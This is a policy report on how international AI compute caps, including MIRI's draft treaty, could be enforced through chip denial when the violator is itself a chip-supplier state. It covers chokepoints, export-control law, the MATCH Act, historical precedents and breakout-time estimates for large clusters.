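# Enforcing AI compute caps against the states that make the chips

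## Compute caps and the penalty of being cut off from chips

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that states, or the companies in them, may use for artificial intelligence. The researchers who propose such caps mostly fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control, and they want governments to slow or stop the training of larger models. Compute is easier to limit than ideas because outsiders can count chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories.

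No international cap is in force. Researchers have written several drafts, one of which has a complete treaty text with numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

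### What a cap limits

A cap can apply to a single training run, to a cluster of chips or to everything a country owns.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train one model. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. For models that already exist when the treaty starts, any further training would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, because developers have published many of these models openly and nobody can recall the copies.

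The ban's threshold is below the amount of compute that companies already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose the low figure because of an estimate that better methods reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability each year to about a third of the previous year's number. A limit at the present frontier would therefore soon allow much stronger systems. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below current holdings, since it obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

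A cluster limit restricts how fast a group of chips can compute, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The MIRI draft caps only unmonitored clusters. A group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, is legal but must be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips in separate buildings count as one group if they work together or are connected by fast enough links.

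The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training runs. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation, which halves it. At that rate, an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would take 7.3 days to reach the monitored band, at 10^22 FLOP, and two years to reach the banned one, at 10^24.

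The MIRI draft does not limit the total number of chips a country may hold. The closest provision lets the treaty's governing council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly but not to build up a stockpile. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds production limits in two.

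### Who makes the chips

Engineers first design an AI chip's circuits. A fabrication plant then uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon with light, etches the silicon, and deposits new layers on it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Other plants make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

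Each step is a chokepoint, controlled by one or a few firms that others cannot soon replace. In fabrication, Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026), on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, lists the runners-up in the same ranking as South Korea's Samsung, with 5.9%, and China's SMIC, with 5.4% after its revenue grew by 20% that quarter. These shares cover many kinds of chips, including simple ones that manage power, and TSMC's hold on the most advanced processors is tighter.

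| Step | Leading firms | State | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States | The vast majority of AI chips | Scher and colleagues |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Every EUV machine | Scher and colleagues |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced processors | Scher and colleagues |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (first two), United States | All high-bandwidth memory | Koopmanschap and Barten |
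| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | No rival of similar scale or yield | Koopmanschap and Barten |

The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are the main supplier states, meaning those with legal authority over a chokepoint. Japan and Germany, which supply materials and parts, rank just below them.

Taiwan and China are awkward cases. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but its disputed status might keep it from signing. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound without joining, as it already does with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. China buys foreign chips but has a growing supply chain of its own, so being cut off from foreign chips would hurt it less than it would hurt a state that makes none.

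### Enforcing a cap against an importer

Suppose a state that has large data centres, but no part in making chips, joins MIRI's draft treaty. Within 120 days it must find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move the chips into declared facilities and hand over a register of their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP it must also submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.

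To cheat, this state needs chips that are missing from the register. Old chips are easier to hide than new ones, because inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to its installation, and a lost shipment would leave a gap in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably pick out data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They also describe a survey of public sources in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but the large data centres it could identify held only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies have better means, including informants and intercepted communications, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could find a site with 1,000 chips.

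That uncertainty matters because small sites are enough to break the rule. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, and 1,000 would do so in 12 days. The other parties may well learn of a forbidden run only after it has finished. Refusing chips then cannot undo the run, but it can limit the next one, and the threat of refusal may deter the first run.

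Under the draft, a state that another party suspects of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If its answer does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China acting by consensus, for an inspection. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the council calling for one. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

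Chips would be refused through the draft's trade rules, although that list does not mention refusal by name. No party may sell or transfer AI chips without authorisation from the treaty's technical body, which would presume approval for sales between members and denial for sales to outsiders. Chipmaking machines get no presumption of approval even between members, because a factory can keep making chips for many years after its owner leaves the treaty. The technical body could treat a violator like an outsider by no longer approving its orders. Supplier states could go further by using their own export controls to withhold spare parts, software updates and repairs.

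The damage to the importer would grow with time. AI chips last only a few years, so its data centres would age without replacements while everyone else's improved. It could not make its own chips, because that would take an EUV machine from ASML and much else from the same small group of firms. It might still rent computing power abroad, since the draft lets outsiders use monitored data centres remotely, but Scher and colleagues note that members could close off this route too. Much of the penalty's appeal is that the suppliers would lose some sales but risk no soldiers.

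### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Governments already refuse each other chips, though out of national rivalry and not to enforce a cap. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and tightened those restrictions shortly before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

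After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. None of the eight items limits computing power. The White House announced the same two measures but called AI "super intelligence", the term Donald Trump prefers. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts in the article saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

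At the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance. They differed over how far to go. Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

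Neither summit produced a limit on training runs, clusters or chip stocks. The president who is more reluctant to regulate leads the government that has authority over the design of most AI chips.

### The case that supplier states escape the penalty

The trouble with chip denial appears as soon as the violator is itself a supplier. Set out as an argument, the worry runs as follows:

1. The distinctive penalty for breaking a compute cap is to lose access to chips, and to the machines, parts and servicing behind them.
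2. The supplier states control these goods.
3. Nobody can deny a state goods that it controls.
4. Therefore a supplier state that breaks the cap does not face the cap's distinctive penalty.

Cutting off a violator's chip supply is a distinctive penalty for breaking a compute cap because it withholds the same goods that the cap limits, which also reduces the violator's ability to break the cap again. Sanctions, visa bans and the threat of force are also available, as they are under almost any treaty.

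The MIRI draft formally treats supplier states like all others. A sale from an American chip company to an American data centre would need the technical body's authorisation, just as an export would. But while another country's export office can block shipments to an importer that violates the agreement, a supplier that violates it would be ordered to block its own companies' sales. Koopmanschap and Barten consider control of new chips technically sound because, in the worst case, the parties could halt production at a handful of plants. However, they set aside questions of sovereignty, and a halt would depend on the states where the plants are located.

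One weakness in the argument is that the supplier states control the chips only as a group. To be safe from denial, a state would need to control every step itself, and no state in the table does. The next section covers whether the other suppliers could in fact cut one of them off. The section after that covers timing, since a shortage that took years to take effect would do little against a training run that takes months.

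Even if the argument holds, a supplier state might still face consequences for breaking a cap. Other parties could resume their own training or restrict trade in other goods. Voters, courts and companies at home might object, inspectors might expose the violation early, and other parties might be able to switch off some chips. Later sections examine each of these possibilities, and then whether a treaty can be fair if it imposes the same duties on every party but can punish only some.

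## Whether one supplier state can be cut off by the others

The claim that nobody can deny chips to the supplier states as a group is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody can deny chips to any single member.

The supplier states as a group are almost safe from being cut off, because no outsider makes EUV machines or processors as good as Nvidia's, or has anything comparable to withhold. China comes closest to independence. Its engineers have made advanced chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and yields fewer usable chips, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But China bought those machines from ASML too. China does have minerals that chipmakers need, which this report discusses under trade retaliation.

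The other supplier states may be able to cut off any one member, since no member controls every step of chip production. Whether they would do so depends on their laws, their alliances and their willingness to take the risk.

### What each supplier must import

The gaps differ from state to state:

| State | What it controls | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, EUV light sources, many of the machines that etch silicon and deposit layers | EUV machines, most advanced fabrication and packaging, most high-bandwidth memory, Japanese materials |
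| Netherlands | EUV machines | Finished AI chips; light sources and optics for its own machines |
| Taiwan | Most advanced fabrication and packaging | Chip designs, design software, EUV machines, most high-bandwidth memory, Japanese materials |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, some advanced fabrication | Most AI chip designs, design software, EUV machines, Japanese materials |

The United States has the widest range of capabilities but still cannot make a leading AI chip alone. Nvidia owns no chip factories. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, no plant in the United States would receive new EUV machines. The United States depends less on other countries for memory because Micron is an American company, but Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

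New factories in Arizona reduce American dependence on Taiwan. TSMC began volume production there in late 2024, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first wafer of Blackwell AI processors from an American plant. TSMC has said that Arizona will have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once it finishes all the plants it has planned. Packaging is further behind. The first Blackwell wafers had to go to Taiwan to be packaged, and in 2025 the American firm Amkor expected its packaging plant in Arizona to start production in 2028. Intel also makes advanced chips in Arizona, though it has mostly made its own processors rather than Nvidia's.

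None of this reduces American dependence on the Netherlands. Each new plant needs more EUV machines, and then parts, software and engineers to keep them running. Sales related to machines already installed brought ASML 3.3 billion euros in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its total, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

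The Netherlands is in a very different position because the lithography machines it makes cannot train an AI model. A Dutch developer that wanted to break the cap would need imported AI chips, which the other parties could refuse to supply, as they could to any importer. The Netherlands could use ASML as protection only by threatening to withhold the company's machines in return.

That threat would be hard to sustain, because ASML does not make its machines alone. In *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, the AI researcher Casteels (2026) explains that an ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the light sources, and the German company Zeiss supplies the optics. Less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue of more than 32 billion euros came from Europe. The other suppliers would still have little reason to withhold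 parts from ASML, since they need its machines themselves. They would lose much less by refusing to supply finished chips to Dutch data centres.

Taiwan would be the hardest of the four to cut off quickly, because the plants are on its soil. A Taiwanese government determined to break the cap could order TSMC to keep wafers meant for foreign customers, and TSMC already has the masks, the patterned plates used to print those customers' current designs. If the other states cut Taiwan off, it could not easily move on to new designs without American design software. It would also lose new machines and spare parts from ASML, and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that carry the pattern, from Japan. Taiwan's plants might still run for some time on the equipment and supplies they already have. The next section discusses how long.

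South Korea has some capacity at nearly every stage of AI chip production. Samsung makes memory, fabricates advanced processors and packages them, so in principle it could produce a complete AI chip. But Samsung is a distant second to TSMC in contract chipmaking and depends on the same Dutch machines and American software as TSMC. Even SK Hynix, another Korean company, turned to TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest memory stacks.

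### How American law extends to foreign machines

An export control normally covers goods that leave the country imposing it. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad, if those goods or the equipment that produced them are the direct product of American technology or software. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that by early 2025 the Commerce Department had widened the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American integrated circuits. The department also treated chips from factories with American equipment as American, so practically every chip in the world counted as American.

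Under the rule, ASML could need permission from Washington to ship a Dutch machine to a Chinese customer. In 2020, the United States extended the rule to chips that foreign plants made for the Chinese company Huawei with American equipment. Taiwan's TSMC then stopped taking orders from Huawei, which had been one of its largest customers.

No American ally has a meaningful equivalent, according to CSIS. The Dutch government can still require licences for exports from the Netherlands. In 2023 it extended that requirement to more kinds of chipmaking equipment, under an EU provision that lets member states add controls on public security grounds. But it cannot tell a Taiwanese or Korean company what to do with a machine that ASML has already sold.

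Dutch policy is also poorly suited to penalising one country. In written answers to parliament in June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), described export control as country-neutral, with each application judged on its merits, and said that a control is not an export ban. A blanket refusal to supply American plants would break with these principles, but it would be possible. The Netherlands withdrew ASML's licence to send its most advanced machines to China in 2019, and a government can refuse licences one at a time until nothing is shipped. CSIS found that the allies generally have the authority to control advanced chip equipment, but that their willingness and capacity to enforce controls also matter.

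The American rule lets Washington forbid a delivery but not order one. If the Dutch government refused to license EUV machines for export to Arizona, no American regulation could force their delivery. Washington could retaliate by withholding the light sources made in San Diego, or by forbidding ASML to sell to some of its Asian customers. Neither step would replace the missing machines. And because those customers make the chips that American companies buy, retaliation on that scale would deepen the American shortage.

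### Dependence on American protection

The smaller suppliers also rely on the United States for their defence. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea under a 1953 treaty. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, whose strongest member by far is the United States. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, but it buys most of its weapons there and hopes for American help if China attacks. A government in Taipei or Seoul considering a chip embargo against Washington would have to weigh the risk to its defence as well as to its exports.

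The United States has used this dependence before to make both governments give up a technology. In the early 1970s South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. American officials warned in 1975 that the purchase would endanger financing for South Korea's next nuclear power reactor and its wider relationship with the United States. They also pressed the French and Canadian suppliers. Seoul cancelled the plant in early 1976.

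Stopping Taiwan took longer. It had been working towards a nuclear weapon since China's first nuclear test in 1964. Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in 1976 that Taiwan would not extract plutonium, and the following year the United States made it dismantle related facilities, but research continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist and CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence of the work. The United States then had Taiwan shut down the research reactor at the centre of the programme.

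Like these programmes, a violation of a compute cap would be secret, valuable to the state and alarming to its protector. The United States succeeded both times without a total embargo, because it could threaten to withdraw loans, reactor fuel, arms and ultimately protection. The Taiwanese case also shows that promises can be broken, since the first settlement did not hold and it took an informant to expose the rest. Building a bomb takes years, which gave American officials time to find out and apply pressure, but a forbidden training run might take days or weeks.

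No supplier state put pressure on the United States in either case, and none has made it abandon a strategic technology by threatening to withdraw something it needs.

### When Japan restricted South Korea

Supplier states have sometimes denied each other chip materials. On July 4, 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: photoresists, hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean silicon, and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in displays. Japan made roughly 90% of the world's photoresists and fluorinated polyimide, and about 70% of its high-purity hydrogen fluoride. Samsung and SK Hynix depended on photoresists and hydrogen fluoride to make chips that accounted for a large part of South Korea's exports.

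Tokyo cited security concerns. Most observers linked the decision to a dispute over forced labour during Japan's colonial rule of Korea, because the previous year South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims.

The controls quickly changed trade but hardly affected chip production. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell sharply within weeks and reached zero in August 2019. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running by using stocks, other suppliers and the imports that Japan licensed. Korean companies learned to make hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking, and a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium supplied some photoresist. By 2022, South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride were more than 80% below their 2018 level. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, when relations between the two governments improved.

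Japan's export restrictions on South Korea are the best available evidence of what happens when one chip supplier restricts another. Japan acted against a neighbour and fellow American ally over a dispute much smaller than the violation of an AI treaty would be, so it is hard to believe that suppliers would never punish one another. But the restrictions did not change South Korea's position on the court rulings, and Japanese producers lost a market that they did not fully recover.

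A complete cut-off might have a larger effect than this episode suggests. Japan required licences but continued to issue some of them, so Korean factories never faced a real embargo. Hydrogen fluoride is also easier to replace than an EUV machine. Several companies outside Japan already knew how to make it, and Korean chemists could learn to purify it further in a year or so, whereas nobody has managed to copy an EUV machine and sell it.

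### The Greenland dispute

Events in January 2026 came closer to the hardest case, a European embargo against the United States. President Trump threatened new tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, that resisted an American takeover of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom. The new tariffs would have been 10% from February 1 and 25% from June 1, according to *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), an analysis that the Brussels think tank Bruegel published while the threat still stood.

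Bruegel urged the European Union to respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation that lets the EU retaliate when another country uses trade or investment to force a political decision on it or a member state. The EU can, for example, impose tariffs, limit exports or exclude foreign firms from public contracts. The member states must first agree by qualified majority that coercion has occurred, which normally requires 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government can veto the decision, so the United States could not block it by winning over just one member state.

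The Dutch think tank DenkWerk proposed the more drastic step of restricting ASML's exports to the United States. This would have affected Intel, Micron and TSMC's plants in Arizona, and used the one European product that American chipmakers cannot buy elsewhere.

Europe did neither. Trump dropped the tariff threat on January 21, after talks in Davos with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, and spoke of a framework for a future agreement on Greenland. The prospect of European retaliation may have contributed, but so may falling share prices and opposition within the United States. The dispute ended before it was clear whether European governments would have retaliated.

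The instrument deals with coercion, and an American company that broke a compute cap by training too large a model would not be coercing anyone. The EU could use the instrument only later, if the United States threatened the Netherlands with tariffs for withholding machines. Withholding the machines in the first place would need another legal basis, such as Dutch export licensing. The procedure is also slow. The European Commission may take up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have another eight to ten weeks to decide.

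Even so, it could matter to a Dutch government weighing an embargo. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, and without EU support it would have to face American retaliation with only its own resources. A credible promise that the whole EU would respond on its behalf would make an embargo less risky.

### The MATCH Act

A dispute that is still open gives a better idea of how the Netherlands behaves under American pressure. In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to stop China from buying and maintaining advanced chipmaking machines. Since the machines come partly from allies, the bill would make those allies adopt American restrictions. The procedure in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which a House committee considered that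 month, has four steps:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies list the machines that count as chokepoints and the Chinese plants that make advanced chips.
2. Meanwhile, American diplomats ask each allied supplier to adopt equivalent controls.
3. After 240 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that every allied supplier has done so, or name those that have not.
4. For the countries they name, the Commerce Department must impose American controls on the machines, either directly or through the American parts inside them.

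The draft leaves the department little discretion. The department may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. The controls cover foreign products with any controlled American content, which Casteels notes includes nearly everything ASML builds. An ally that adopts its own restrictions can have the American ones lifted, but the American ones return within 60 days of a finding that the ally has weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

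The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, according to its release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). By July lawmakers wanted to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures on chip exports, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan the last approval it needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days. The version described there gives allies 150 days. Negotiators also softened the rules on maintenance, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a flat ban. As of December 5 the bill was not yet law.

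ASML earned 33% of its revenue from China in 2025 and expected about 20% in 2026, according to figures that a member of parliament cited in a question to the Dutch government. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales to China are at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually mention.

The Dutch response has hardened over the year. In June Sjoerdsma objected to any American law that applied outside American territory but would not speculate about countermeasures. In November the foreign ministry told Politico that such laws were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the government was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill from passing. If it passed anyway, the Dutch would ask Washington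 not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report that Ma cites.

The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, then said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and on December 2 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Both remarks appear in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in a quarrel between Western allies, but Dutch reporting also describes a growing campaign against the bill. The Dutch parliament wrote directly to American lawmakers, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten then announced a personal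 appeal to Congress.

A fifth of the revenue of the Netherlands' largest technology company is in question, but the Dutch government has so far tried to change American policy only through letters, lobbying and visits, and has talked of joint countermeasures later. A violation of a compute cap would probably do less direct harm to Dutch business, which suggests that the government would be even slower to stop machine deliveries over one. It might act faster if ministers believed that the American training run endangered everybody, because survival would then be at stake.

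### Is ASML real leverage?

European writers disagree about how much power ASML gives the continent. Casteels describes the optimistic view but rejects it. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel speak of sovereignty through indispensability, meaning that Europe can bargain with Washington because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep advanced machines away from China. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by AI researchers about the continent's technological future, also treats ASML as one of Europe's few remaining sources of leverage.

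CSIS quotes an American official who told Reuters, after the first large package of chip controls in 2022, that unilateral measures would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined. The MATCH Act is also evidence that the United States depends on its allies, since Congress would not need a procedure for bringing them into line if American companies made all the important chipmaking machines.

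Casteels accepts that the chokepoint is real but argues that Europe cannot use it freely. Member states control exports, so Washington can deal with The Hague alone and bypass the EU. ASML's customers are in Asia and the United States, and many of its parts come from abroad. When the Netherlands restricted ASML's exports in 2019 and again in 2023, it acted in line with American priorities both times. Casteels thinks the United States could do without Dutch consent far more easily than the Dutch could replace American markets and components.

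The US government has other ways to apply pressure. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. The restriction lasted nearly three weeks, and Casteels takes it as a sign that one directive can easily cut Europeans off. If the Dutch government withheld lithography machines, it could expect a similar restriction, which would affect European businesses long before American chip plants missed their next machine delivery.

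Casteels is persuasive about the dispute over China, where the United States wants the Netherlands to stop selling. American law can block many of those sales without Dutch agreement. An embargo against the United States would be different, because Washington would need the machines themselves and has no substitute for them. The company is therefore most useful as leverage in the situation Dutch governments have most wanted to avoid, an open economic conflict with their main ally. That makes it a poor tool for everyday bargaining, though it might still work as a last resort if Washington believed The Hague would use it.

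### The United States and the three smaller suppliers

The other supplier states could cut off the Netherlands and South Korea, and probably Taiwan too. The Netherlands buys its AI chips from abroad. South Korea could make some of its own, but only with Dutch machines and American software that it would soon struggle to maintain or replace. Taiwan could hold out longer because the chip factories are there. The United States could act alone against any of the three, under a law that already covers most of the world's chips, and could make threats about defence as well as trade. It has already forced Taiwan and South Korea to abandon nuclear weapons programmes, and nothing about their place in the chip industry suggests that they could defy it over a training run.

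The other supplier states control enough of chip production to stop the United States from making new AI chips, but they probably would not do it. They would have to accept retaliation from the country that protects them, and there is little sign from the smaller cases of 2026 that they would. They might also have to act without a formal finding against the United States, because the council in the MIRI draft decides by consensus and the American government could block one.

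Taiwan and South Korea could hurt the United States most quickly, but they are also the suppliers least free to try. Taiwan makes the processors and South Korea makes most of the memory, and losing either would affect American data centres long before a shortage of lithography machines did. But both countries have armed opponents nearby and count on American help against them. The Netherlands has more room to refuse because it has the EU behind it and no hostile army on its border. However, it would be withholding machines that make future chips, so American companies would still have every chip they already own and every EUV machine already installed.

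## How long a cut-off would take to have an effect

A chip embargo stops new chips from entering a country but leaves the installed ones running, and a forbidden training run uses the installed ones. The embargo can therefore stop the run only if the violator has too few chips to finish it, or if the chips wear out before the run ends.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors who tracked every new chip would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. Punishing a violator is harder, because the chips it already owns stay useful for years.

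### Calculating the breakout time

Breakout time runs from a state's decision to break the cap to its completion of the forbidden training. A short formula gives the computing part of it:

time = cap / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves in practice. Chips lose the rest mostly while they wait for data from memory or from each other. Take 100,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 989 × 10^12 operations a second, at 40% utilisation:

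100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP a second

At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, takes about 7 hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days. Both runs would be 2.5 times faster under the MIRI researchers' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

By late 2026 some clusters are more than ten times that size. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and should have 1.82 million in early 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from chips' 8-bit speed rather than their 16-bit speed, which usually makes little difference. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI expected a site at Nusajaya, in Malaysia, to reach about 490,000 by October 2026.

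The table applies the formula to these sites and to two smaller, invented clusters, again at 40% utilisation.

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cluster (invented) | 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| Medium cluster (invented) | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 9.6 months |
| Horinger, China | 81,000 | 8.7 hours | 36 days |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 490,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days |
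| Colossus 2, United States | 1,112,000 | 38 minutes | 2.6 days |

A real violation would take longer, because developers have to prepare code and data, and runs fail and restart. Three companies share Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that a whole site does not necessarily work on one training run. But even a tenth of Colossus 2 would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over six hours. The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint, and in that time the full site could do more than 50 runs of that size.

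A violator could also spread the work over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Twenty such groups would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster, although slower connections between them would probably reduce utilisation.

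### Where the installed chips are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted about 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world.

The estimate comes mainly from customs records, which are useful because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is still rising. It was 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. China's share would be about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are slower models.

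The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because little about them is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers evading American export controls had also brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in China. If China could gather 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place, those chips would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days.

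The Netherlands has very little AI computing power by comparison. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that all of Europe will have about 5% of the world's total in 2031, and the Dutch share can only be a fraction of that. Google and Microsoft own some of the largest data centres in the country, so a Dutch government that wanted their chips might have to seize them. Dutch developers can rent chips elsewhere, since a system's location does not determine who uses it (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025), but an embargo could cover rentals too.

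If the United States has 72% of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, it has about 12 million. It could lose 99% of them and still have more than the 100,000 in the worked example.

### How long AI chips last

AI chips generally last several years, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the exact figure as controversial. Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. Critics, including the investor Michael Burry, think two or three years is more realistic.

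That dispute is mostly about money. A company replaces a working chip when a newer one does the same job with much less electricity. A state under embargo could not buy the newer chip, so it would keep using the old one until it failed.

Physical failure would shrink a violator's stock of chips slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced more than half of them to the chips or their memory. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 10% a year. At that rate, a stock would take six to seven years to halve. Older chips may fail faster, and an embargo on spare parts would make repairs harder, but a violator could take parts from some servers to repair others.

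The American stock of AI chips is also young. According to Epoch AI, sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. If chips last six years, most of the stock has at least four years left. Some chips have reached their buyers but are not yet running, so a country's capacity could keep growing for a while after deliveries stopped.

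### How long chip plants run without foreign help

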